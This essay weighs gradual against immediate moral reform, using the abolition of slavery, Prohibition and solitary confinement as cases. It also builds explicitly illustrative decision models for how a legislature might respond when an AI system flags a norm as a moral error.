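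Gradualists said that slavery had made people unfit for freedom, so they needed preparation. Heyrick compared this to telling someone gasping in a plague hospital that he must stay until he has learned to enjoy fresh air. If slavery causes the unfitness, keeping people enslaved can't cure it. Gradualists also said that a starving man should not sit down at once to a banquet. Heyrick answered that nobody rescues a man gradually from the jaws of a shark. The two comparisons rest on different assumptions about whether freedom itself could harm a freed person, which is a factual question.

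Her evidence was Thomas Clarkson's survey of more than 500,000 emancipated people, many of them freed suddenly in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. She reported that he had found no case of bad behaviour among them. That claim is too strong, because Haitian soldiers killed most of the remaining French colonists in 1804, ten years after France had recognised the slaves' freedom. But Napoleon had by then sent an army to restore slavery, so the case is stronger evidence against taking freedom back than against granting it quickly.

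Heyrick's political argument was that moderation gained the abolitionists nothing, because gradual emancipation angered planters as much as immediate emancipation did. She thought delay also lost them public support, because people act on a wrong when they first see it clearly and get used to it if the date for ending it is distant. Gradual emancipation would therefore "beget a gradual indifference to emancipation itself". The years after the 1792 vote fit her account, though war and the Haitian uprising also quietened the campaign. She urged readers to stop buying slave-grown sugar and claimed that slavery would end if one person in ten did so, a figure nobody tested. In 1830 the national Anti-Slavery Society dropped its commitment to gradual abolition, under pressure from women's societies that helped to fund it.

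John Stuart Mill answered Burke's argument more directly in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Defenders of men's authority over women appealed to the experience of mankind, but Mill replied that mankind had tried only one arrangement, so experience could not have shown it to be better than the alternative. Nor had anyone chosen it after weighing the options. He thought it began with men's greater strength, which the law later turned into a right. Men also brought women up to accept it, so women's silence was poor evidence of their consent. Mill argued that if women really can't do a job, no law needs to forbid it, and that lifting the ban would let everyone find out. This would also add to the experience that conservatives claim to value.

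Mill's reply doesn't work for every reform, because lifting a ban is different from imposing a new rule. A woman who preferred to stay at home could still do so after Parliament opened the professions, whereas China's one-child limit did not leave couples free to carry on as before.

Martin Luther King wrote his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in April 1963 to answer eight white clergymen who had called his protests unwise and badly timed. He replied that the organisers had already postponed the marches to avoid disturbing a mayoral election, and that shopkeepers had promised to take down segregation signs but mostly hadn't. For black Americans, he wrote, "Wait" had "almost always meant 'Never'". He rejected the idea that time alone cures injustice, because people can use time well or badly.

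King also gave a test for unjust laws, which fits most of the conditions above. He considered a law unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but does not follow it, or if the minority had no part in making it because its members could not vote. Alabama's segregation laws failed on both counts. The test doesn't determine what should replace such laws, but it identifies the norms whose age is the weakest evidence that they are good.

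### Pennsylvania's gradual law

In 1780, Pennsylvania became the first American state to pass a gradual emancipation act, as People Not Property's *Gradual Emancipation Acts* records. The act freed nobody immediately. Children born to enslaved mothers after 1 March 1780 had to serve their mother's owner until they were 28, and people born earlier stayed slaves for life if their owners registered them in time. An earlier draft had set the age at 18 for women and 21 for men.

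Suppose a child under this law began useful work at ten and died at 55. He would work 18 of those 45 years, or 40% of his working life, without wages or later compensation. His owner would have to feed him as a small child but would get back that cost, and probably more, from his labour. The children the law was meant to free therefore bore most of the cost of the transition.

The law did reduce slavery. The federal census counted about 3,700 slaves in Pennsylvania in 1790 and about 1,700 in 1800, though these figures leave out the children serving their terms. A few people remained enslaved until the state ended slavery completely in 1847. According to the timeline in *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, Philadelphia Quakers banned slaveholding in 1776, but many took years to comply, partly because the state's gradual law allowed them to wait. The timeline gives no figures,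 but if it is right, the law weakened a stricter rule that the Quakers had already adopted.

Other northern states copied the method. Slate's *History of American Slavery* (2015) reports that New York passed its act in 1799 and still had slaves in 1827, and that New Jersey passed its act in 1804 and still had some when the Civil War began. The waiting period also gave owners time to sell people to the South. State laws forbade this, but officials rarely enforced them, according to People Not Property's *Stories About Gradual Emancipation*. Sojourner Truth, later a famous abolitionist, learned that her owner planned to sell her out of New York before the state freed its remaining slaves in 1827, and she left with her baby daughter. Her five-year-old son had already ended up in Alabama, and she had to go to court to get him back.

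Massachusetts took a faster route. Its highest court ruled in 1783 that slavery was incompatible with the state's new constitution, and slavery there declined quickly, although People Not Property finds that it continued until at least 1795. Immediate abolition, too, was slower in practice than on paper. It seems to have caused no disorder, but Massachusetts had few slaves, so its experience is weak evidence about a colony like Jamaica, where slaves were more than four fifths of the population.

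The best defence of gradual laws is that nothing better could have passed. That may be true of New York, where the legislature failed to pass even a gradual bill in 1785. But while this argument justifies a legislator in accepting half a reform, it gives campaigners no reason to ask for only half, and Heyrick's complaint was against campaigners.

### Apprenticeship and Antigua

Britain's emancipation act came into force on 1 August 1834. It freed enslaved children under six at once and made all other enslaved people "apprentices", who had to work forty and a half hours a week for their former owners without wages. Field workers were to serve six years and others four. Apprentices could sell their remaining time to other employers or buy their freedom early at an appraised price. Special magistrates could send them to the workhouse or order up to fifty lashes for men. The act banned flogging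 women, but magistrates sent many of them to the workhouse treadmill. Griffith Hughes describes the aim as "resocializing" the workforce to wage discipline, although the apprentices worked without wages for most of the week.

Antigua and Bermuda rejected apprenticeship and freed everyone at once. Griffith Hughes explains Antigua's choice by its dense population, its resident owners and the high cost of imported food. Readex's *Envisaging Freedom on the Eve of Emancipation* reports that enslaved people there had also voiced "deeply rooted" opposition to apprenticeship in October 1833.

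Jamaica's sugar output fell by half despite four years of preparation for freedom, while Antigua freed its enslaved workers immediately and its output held up. But Jamaica had far more spare land. Abolitionist visitors emphasized Antigua's 1839 crop, which was nearly double the average for the last five years of slavery, but that was one good year, and there was drought in two of the earlier years of freedom. Antigua's owners had chosen immediate freedom because they expected to keep their workers, and their legislature passed a contract law that tied a worker's cottage to work on the estate. Antigua's experience therefore doesn't establish that immediate emancipation would have kept Jamaica's plantations running.

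Antigua's experience counts against the claim that freedom without preparation would lead to massacre and idleness. Neither followed there, or elsewhere when the colonies ended apprenticeship for everyone on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers. The Quaker Joseph Sturge had toured the islands and published a book on what he saw, which Griffith Hughes credits with helping to end the system. By then caution had also become a reason to act quickly. After the Jamaican uprising of 1831, the Baptist missionary William Knibb persuaded Viscount Howick, a minister at the Colonial Office, that only immediate emancipation would prevent another.

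### Who paid for the transition

| Place | Who became free, and when | What the enslaved paid | What owners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1780 | Children born after the act, at 28 | Up to 28 years without wages | That labour, but no cash |
| Most British colonies, 1834 | Children under six at once, and others by 1838 | 40.5 unpaid hours a week for four years | That labour and a share of £20 million |
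| Antigua, 1834 | Everyone, at once | No further unpaid work | A share of £20 million |
| Haiti, 1794 | Everyone, after a revolt | Years of war, then payments to France from 1825 | Payments from the Haitian state |

The British government first offered planters a loan of £15 million and twelve years of apprenticeship. In the bargaining, abolitionists got the term halved, and the planters' allies turned the loan into a gift of £20 million, about £25 for each enslaved person. Planters had asked for £64 million, according to Heyrick, who thought any compensation should go first to the slaves "for long years of uncompensated labour".

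The apprentices' unpaid work compensated their owners a second time. Forty and a half hours a week is four and a half nine-hour days, or 234 days a year. At sixpence a day, an invented but modest figure, an apprentice's labour over four years was worth about £23, nearly as much as the Treasury paid his owner for him. Owners did have to supply food or land for growing it, so their net gain was smaller. British taxpayers funded the Treasury's payments. The government borrowed the money and repaid the last of the debt in 2015, so descendants of the enslaved who lived in Britain had helped to pay it off.

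In Haiti's harsher case, the freed people and their descendants compensated the owners. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the colonists' lost property, a sum later cut to 90 million. Haiti had to borrow to pay, and the debt burdened it for generations.

A conservative may answer that paying slave owners to drop their opposition did less harm than a war would have, and the American Civil War, which killed some 700,000 people, makes that plausible. But paying owners to accept abolition is different from paying them because they deserve it, and neither reason explains why Parliament gave the enslaved nothing.

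### Norms for which slowness is reasonable

Burke's and Hayek's case for slow change is strongest when the people who follow a norm also live with its results. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter cassava, then leave part of it for two days before eating it. This process removes cyanide. A cook who skipped some steps would notice no harm at first, because the remaining poison builds up over years, so an intelligent reformer could easily advise her to skip them. The cook has good reason to stay with a method that keeps her family healthy, and she is free to try another. Many customs about food, craft, language and manners are like this, and people who change them quickly may lose knowledge that no one wrote down.

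Oakeshott and Cohen are more persuasive about shared goods, such as a village school or a minority language, where mostly the same people would lose the old good and get its replacement. Their arguments are weaker when keeping the good depends on someone else serving against their will. People who love a ceremony can ask others to respect it, but they can't require a daughter to leave school to perform it.

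Chesterton's advice to learn a rule's purpose before abolishing it applies to nearly every norm, because finding out the purpose usually takes little effort compared with the harm of abolishing the rule by mistake. AI could reduce that effort by searching old debates and court records for the reason legislators passed a law. The inquiry needs a deadline, or opponents of a reform can prolong it forever. Old records also leave out many of the people a rule harmed.

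Marriage and family norms are harder to judge. Adults in many countries can now object to them, leave them and vote on them, which gives long-standing arrangements some weight. But children cannot, and a wife without money of her own may not be able to leave. Where only some of the people under a norm can object, it is reasonable to let those who object depart from it, as Mill proposed, before making everyone else change.

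These arguments support factory farming less than people who think of it as an old practice might expect. The animals can't add their experience to the wisdom that traditions accumulate. The practice is also new, since most chickens lived in small outdoor flocks until the middle of the twentieth century. Someone who trusts tradition over recent invention has a reason to be suspicious of keeping chickens in cages.

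## How should the cost of delay be weighed against the cost of premature reform?

A parliament can't put off every decision until Burke's admirers and Heyrick's agree. For each norm, it has to judge how likely the norm is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake in either direction would do, and how long that mistake would take to undo. The simple arithmetic below combines these judgements. Most of the numbers are made up, so they can show which judgements matter most but not what to do about any real norm.

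### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 accepted norms, of which 5% are moral errors. It flags 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound norms. It therefore flags 40 errors and 95 sound norms, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 95 | 30% |
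| The system catches every error | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| It wrongly flags only 2% of sound norms | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Only 1% of the norms are errors | 8 | 99 | 7% |

In the starting case, 5% of norms are errors, so sound norms outnumber errors by nineteen to one. Cutting false flags therefore helps far more than catching the last few errors. The share of norms that are errors matters just as much, and nobody knows it. The 5% is the figure Williams used to illustrate his disjunctive argument.

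False alarms also take up time. A parliament that could hold one serious inquiry a month would need more than eleven years to investigate 135 alarms, but about five years to investigate 59.

A second reviewer could remove many of the false alarms. If one with the same error rates checked all 135, it would confirm 32 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed alarms would be right. But the reviewer would have to make different mistakes from the first system. Two language models trained on much the same text would probably make many of the same mistakes, and if the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 40% of the confirmed alarms would be right. A panel of people from another country might therefore be a better check than a second AI.

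Developers can't measure these error rates directly, because there is no agreed list of sound and unsound norms. The nearest substitute is to test a model trained only on old texts and count how often its output criticizes practices that still seem sound.

A warning of a moral error can be worth having even if it is probably wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She could buy malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or fund campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that the cages don't matter morally, but if they do, the campaigns would do as much good as 3.8 million healthy years. Given her present beliefs, the campaigns have an expected value of 38,000 healthy years, so she would buy the nets.

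Before deciding, she can pay to find out which view most of the philosophical literature supports.

| How often the literature is right | Her belief that cages matter, if the literature favours the hens | The most she should pay to consult it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% of the time | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | About $300,000 |
| 70% | 2.3% | Nothing |

At 90% accuracy, she would still think it very likely that cages don't matter, but the stakes are so high that she should switch to the hens. At 70%, she would buy the nets whatever she read, so reading would be a waste of money. A detector of moral errors is likewise valuable only if its alarms could change what somebody does, and a small loss of accuracy can take away all of that value.

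### Acting on an alarm or waiting

Many American prisons keep some inmates alone in a cell for 22 hours a day or more. Imagine that an AI system flags long solitary confinement as a moral error, and a state legislature has to choose between banning it now and studying it first. Five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the norm allowing the practice is an error.
- H is the harm the practice does each year if it is an error, mostly to the prisoners.
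- R is the harm a ban would do each year if the norm was sound, such as assaults on guards and other inmates.
- d is the number of years the study would take to settle the question.
- t is the number of years a mistaken ban would last before the legislature repealed it.

If the norm is an error, an immediate ban prevents d years of harm, so the expected gain is pHd. If the norm is sound, the ban does harm for t years, so the expected loss is (1 − p)Rt. The legislature should act now if

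pHd > (1 − p)Rt

With the 30% chance from the starting case, equal yearly harms and a ten-year study, the gain from an immediate ban is 0.3 × 10, or three years' worth of harm, and the loss is 0.7t. The ban is better if the legislature could undo a mistake within about 4.3 years. If the detector raises fewer false flags and p rises to 0.68, that limit rises to about 21 years. The table shows the limit for other ratios of harm.

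| Chance that the norm is an error | Harms equal | Keeping the norm is three times as harmful | The mistaken ban is three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 years | 12.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 68% | 21 years | 64 years | 7.1 years |

The legislature has more control over t than over anything else in the formula, because it decides how hard the new law will be to repeal. AI might also shorten the study. If the study took two years, then with p at 30% and equal harms, an immediate ban would be better only if the legislature could undo a mistake within about ten months. A faster study therefore weakens the case for an immediate ban. It also reduces the expected harm from waiting from three years' worth to about seven months' worth.

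### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out similar rules for irreversible investments. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when the future benefits of preserving it were uncertain. They found that the chance to learn more makes leaving the land alone for now more valuable, and called this added value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

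Suppose a dam would earn 10 million dollars at first, and in later years would have a 60% chance of earning another 100 million and a 40% chance of doing 80 million of damage. The expected later return is 28 million, so building now is worth 38 million. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at 28 million and build at once. If he waits until the facts are known, he will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 60% of 100 million, or 60 million. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two estimates of the value of waiting, or 32 million.

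Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that an irreversible project may still be worth starting at once. If the dam brought in 40 million at first, building now would be worth 68 million, which is more than waiting would be worth. For a norm, the early income corresponds to the harm that prompt reform prevents, H. If H is large enough, it justifies acting before all the facts are known.

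Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found the same kind of value in business decisions, such as whether to build a factory when the price of its product may soon fall. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. Fisher adds that the option to postpone is valuable only because the person deciding will learn something by waiting.

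People can learn some facts only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann contrast research on the medicinal uses of wild plants, which can go on while a forest stands, with oil exploration, where a company may have to drill to learn what is there. Norms involve both kinds of question. Researchers can study the effects of isolation on prisoners without changing any law, but they can learn how prisons would cope without it only from a prison that has stopped using it.

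If only experience can settle the question, a trial is better than either waiting or reforming everywhere. This example keeps the 30% chance and equal harms, and covers the next fifty years.

| Choice | Expected cost, in years' worth of harm |
|---|---|
| Never change the norm | 15 |
| Ban the practice everywhere, and take 20 years to reverse a mistake | 14 |
| Ban it in 5% of prisons for ten years, then follow the result everywhere | 3.2 |

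The trial does so well partly because the example assumes that the legislature can learn everything from 5% of prisons. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about land, where the right amount of early development depends on how much people learn from each extra bit. A trial in a few quiet prisons might reveal little about violent ones, and the legislature would then have to run a bigger trial or accept more doubt.

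### What the rule leaves out

In the prison case, H falls on prisoners and R mostly on guards and other inmates. Adding them together assumes that a benefit to one person can make up for a harm to another. Adding them makes more sense when the same people bear both, as with Oakeshott's small changes to arrangements that people enjoy. For cases where different people bear them, MacAskill and colleagues note that some plausible moral views give extra weight to people who are worse off, and no reasonable view gives them less weight than others. Someone unsure which view is right should therefore give them some extra weight. That would raise H for slaves, prisoners and most other victims of accepted norms.

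Someone who believes in rights may refuse to weigh these costs against each other. If enslaving people violates their rights, it doesn't matter how much abolition raises the price of sugar. Rights also limit what reformers may do. Even officials who believed that China's population would reach four billion were not entitled to sterilise women by force.

The rule also assumes that the wait will settle the question, but people may learn nothing by waiting. Parliament's 1792 decision to end the slave trade gradually set off no inquiry that could have changed anyone's mind about the trade. If p is the same after the wait as before, the delay has caused an expected harm of pHd without improving the decision.

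Reforms create their own defenders, which keeps them in place longer than anyone planned. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, and China's one-child policy supported a large bureaucracy that collected fines. Honest people may also defend a new norm because they grew up with it, and it is hard to tell whether they have learned that it is good or have only got used to it. Old norms gain defenders in the same way. As slavery grew in the United States, each decade of waiting gave owners more property to protect.

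The biggest omission is that waiting can also do irreversible harm. The economists treat preservation as the choice that keeps options open because undeveloped land can still be developed next year. But a later reform can't compensate someone who dies in solitary confinement during the study, or who died on a slave ship while Parliament deliberated. H has to include these deaths at their full weight, with no reduction for a promise to make amends afterwards.

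The people who make this calculation may also be making the moral error. A planter in 1750 would have put H close to zero, because he believed that slaves were content, and R very high, so the result would have confirmed what he already thought. Estimates of H should come partly from the people who bear it, which is why Anderson argues for including them in judging an experiment in living.

### When the doubt is about values

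The chance that a norm is wrong depends on doubts about both facts and values. A study can show how often isolation leads to psychosis, but not how much harm to a guilty man would be justified to protect an innocent one. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating the two kinds of doubt alike where possible. In their method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, a person rates each option by the strength of the reasons for it under each moral theory, multiplies each rating by her confidence in that theory, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

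The method needs a common scale, and for some theories there is more than one natural way to build it. In one example, a man called Harry mostly accepts ordinary morality, on which a unit of human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. He also gives some credence to the view that the two matter equally. He could make them equal by raising the value of animal welfare to the human level or by lowering the value of human welfare to the animal level.

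| Harry's dinner | Ordinary morality | Equality by raising animals | Equality by lowering humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

If Harry is 90% confident in ordinary morality and gives the other 10% to the version of equality that raises animals to the value of humans, chicken scores about −901 and the vegetarian meal 10, so the advice is to choose the vegetarian meal. If he gives the 10% to the version that lowers humans to the value of animals, chicken scores 89 and the vegetarian meal 9, so the advice is to choose chicken, even though he is just as confident in equality.

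The same choice affects the rule for whether to act or wait. When H is the suffering of hens and R is the cost of higher egg prices, someone has to decide how a unit of H compares with a unit of R. On Harry's beliefs, a hen's suffering would count for about a tenth as much as equal human suffering in the first case, and about one nine-thousandth in the second. An AI system that reported a single figure for the balance of harms would hide a choice this large. It could instead show how the answer changes with each assumption and let people see which one they hold.

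MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A theory that someone barely believes can dominate the total if the stakes are enormous according to that theory, and some theories rank options without scoring them. For those they propose borrowing the Borda count from voting theory, in which an option earns more points the more alternatives it beats. They also warn against looking for a choice with no moral risk. Even vegetarianism carries some, because on some views it is good to bring into existence a cow that will have a happy life, and a person who never eats beef gives up that good.

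### Slavery and Prohibition

Abolishing slavery passes the test for immediate action even on very cautious assumptions. A legislator in the 1790s might think slavery is probably acceptable, but admit that if it is wrong, it does twenty times as much harm each year as a mistaken abolition would. France freed its slaves in 1794 and moved to restore slavery in 1802, so a government could undo abolition within eight years. If the choice is between risking eight years of mistaken abolition and risking ten more years of slavery, the legislator should vote for abolition if he thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that slavery is wrong.

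He might object that the harm ratio is too high, as a planter certainly would. But even with equal harms, the rule recommends abolition once he thinks the chance is above 44%, and by then critics had been giving checkable reasons for more than a century. The rule doesn't predict what he will do, since planters in Parliament weighed their own losses rather than everyone's.

In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, hoping to keep the Southern states in the Union. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject, so there would have been no limit on how long the error could last. The states never ratified it. Williams accepts that it might have prevented a disastrous war but thinks this would not have justified it, and that even supporters of slavery should have seen they might be wrong.

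Prohibition was the opposite kind of reform, an ambitious attempt to stamp out a real harm. The United States banned making and selling alcohol from January 1920 to December 1933, nearly 14 years. Suppose a mistaken ban did as much harm each year as mistakenly allowing the trade, and the alternative was to wait ten years. To justify the ban, supporters would have needed to be about 58% sure that allowing the trade was an error. If they had expected to be able to repeal the ban within four years, 29% would have been enough.

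Prohibition was less clearly a mistake than its reputation suggests. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to between 60% and 70%. Fewer people drank themselves to death, but gangs made fortunes and poisonous bootleg liquor killed people. More than half the states had passed their own bans before 1920, so Congress had trials to learn from. But it could learn little from a dry state next to a wet one about the smuggling that a national ban would create.

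Williams criticizes the Eighteenth Amendment for writing the ban on alcohol into the Constitution instead of giving Congress the power to ban it. Later legislators, who would know more about the ban's effects, could then end it only with the large majorities that an amendment requires. His criticism of the drafting is fair, but the amendment probably added less delay than he implies. Congress voted to increase the penalties for selling alcohol as late as 1929, and once opinion turned, repeal passed through Congress and the states in under ten months. Changing enough minds took most of the time, and an easier procedure would not have changed them sooner.

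### Preparing to change course

Williams thinks societies should prepare for moral errors they haven't yet identified, since they can't guard against each one separately. Doing as little as possible would be no safer, because a society would then neglect its duties to help people and would learn nothing. He recommends spending much more on inquiry, including science and ethics, and on spreading good ideas beyond the experts. He also recommends keeping society flexible enough to change quickly once it recognizes a mistake.

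MacAskill and colleagues want more money spent on moral inquiry. They guess that the world spends less than 0.05% of its annual output on asking what people ought to do, which they think may be the most important question for humanity to work on. But more research would not have forced the Quaker meetings to answer the Germantown petition, so money for inquiry is most useful when someone has a duty to respond to the findings.

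Williams argues for flexibility on practical grounds. If the United States decided to stop eating meat, half a million meat-processing workers would need new jobs, farmers would have to plant different crops, and restaurants would have to change their menus. Some American towns were built for cars, with homes so far apart that nobody can manage without one. If driving turned out to be seriously wrong, these towns would have to be almost completely rebuilt. Williams proposes saving for moral emergencies as governments stockpile supplies for military ones.

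Savings could also determine who pays for a reform. In the 1830s Britain borrowed money to compensate slave owners but not slaves. A fund set aside for victims would at least have made it harder for the government to claim it couldn't afford to compensate them, though it would still have had to choose to spend the money on them.

One of Williams's riskier ideas is to consider giving up some privacy so that researchers can collect more social and psychological data. But people wronged by a norm often need privacy to survive. A detailed record of private lives in England in 1955 might have helped researchers show that homosexuality did no harm, and it would also have helped the police find men to prosecute. Williams admits that extreme measures taken for the sake of progress might turn out to be errors that need reversing. Giving up some privacy looks like one of them, unless researchers can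 collect the data without being able to identify anyone.

### Detecting quickly and adopting slowly

Speed is dangerous mainly in adopting reforms, so one proposal is to use AI to speed up the detection of moral errors while keeping adoption slow. AI systems would search for possible errors, gather testimony and set out the arguments in months instead of decades. Legislatures would then test a reform in a few places, give new laws an expiry date, and protect people who object to either the old norm or the new one.

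Each of the three safeguards acts on a different part of the formula. A trial limits how many people a mistaken reform harms. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, limits t. Protected dissent improves the estimates of p, H and R, because objectors can report harms that officials would prefer not to count. The protection would also need to cover AI models, since models trained on text that treats the reform as settled may present its critics as cranks.

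A sunset clause has worked for a serious moral reform. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished hanging for murder in Great Britain on condition that the law would lapse in 1970 unless both Houses voted to keep it, which they did in December 1969. Members who feared a rise in murders could support the law knowing that it would end by default, and by the time of the vote supporters had four years of results to cite.

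The British clause was tolerable because a lapse would have restored a penalty for future crimes. A sunset clause on emancipation would have meant sending freed people back to their owners. Laws can also lapse for reasons unrelated to their effects. In 1994 the United States banned many assault weapons for ten years, and Congress did not renew the ban in 2004, while researchers still disagreed about whether it had worked. So expiry dates are safer on rules that restrict people than on rules that free them.

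Governments can also ignore trials, as China's leaders largely ignored the one in Yicheng. A legislature could avoid this by announcing in advance which result would end a practice and the date by which it must vote.

The main weakness of pairing early detection with slow adoption is that known wrongs continue in the meantime. Britain followed this pattern with slavery, and 145 years separated the Germantown petition from emancipation. Slow adoption also gives those who profit from a wrong time to prepare, as Brazil's slave merchants did before the 1830 deadline for ending the slave trade.

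The rule for acting or waiting doesn't support slow adoption in such a case. If careful inquiry raises p to 95%, the harms are equal, and the further wait would be ten years, immediate reform is better unless a mistake would last more than 190 years. Slow adoption makes sense while there is serious doubt. The pace should increase as the doubt shrinks, because a policy of always going slowly would fail the victims of the clearest errors.

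Medical researchers face a similar choice, and they agree beforehand to stop a trial early if one treatment is plainly better. In 1986 they halted a trial of AZT, the first effective AIDS drug, after 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on the drug. The placebo patients could then have the drug too, but the trial couldn't show how long the benefit lasted. A later trial found that giving AZT to infected people before they had symptoms didn't improve their survival over three years. A legislature that copied this procedure would sometimes spread a reform that was less beneficial than it first looked. It would have to decide beforehand how many such mistakes to accept so that people in other places didn't have to wait longer for good reforms.

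Some relief can begin before the trial ends. During the study of solitary confinement, the legislature could let any prisoner held alone for more than two weeks appeal to a judge, and could move the most vulnerable out of solitary at once. If the practice proved sound, little would be lost, because the prison could still make its case to the judge. Prisoners too ill to appeal would need someone to do it for them. Hens in cages can't appeal, so the only equivalent for them is a minimum standard, such as more space, that applies until the larger question is settled.
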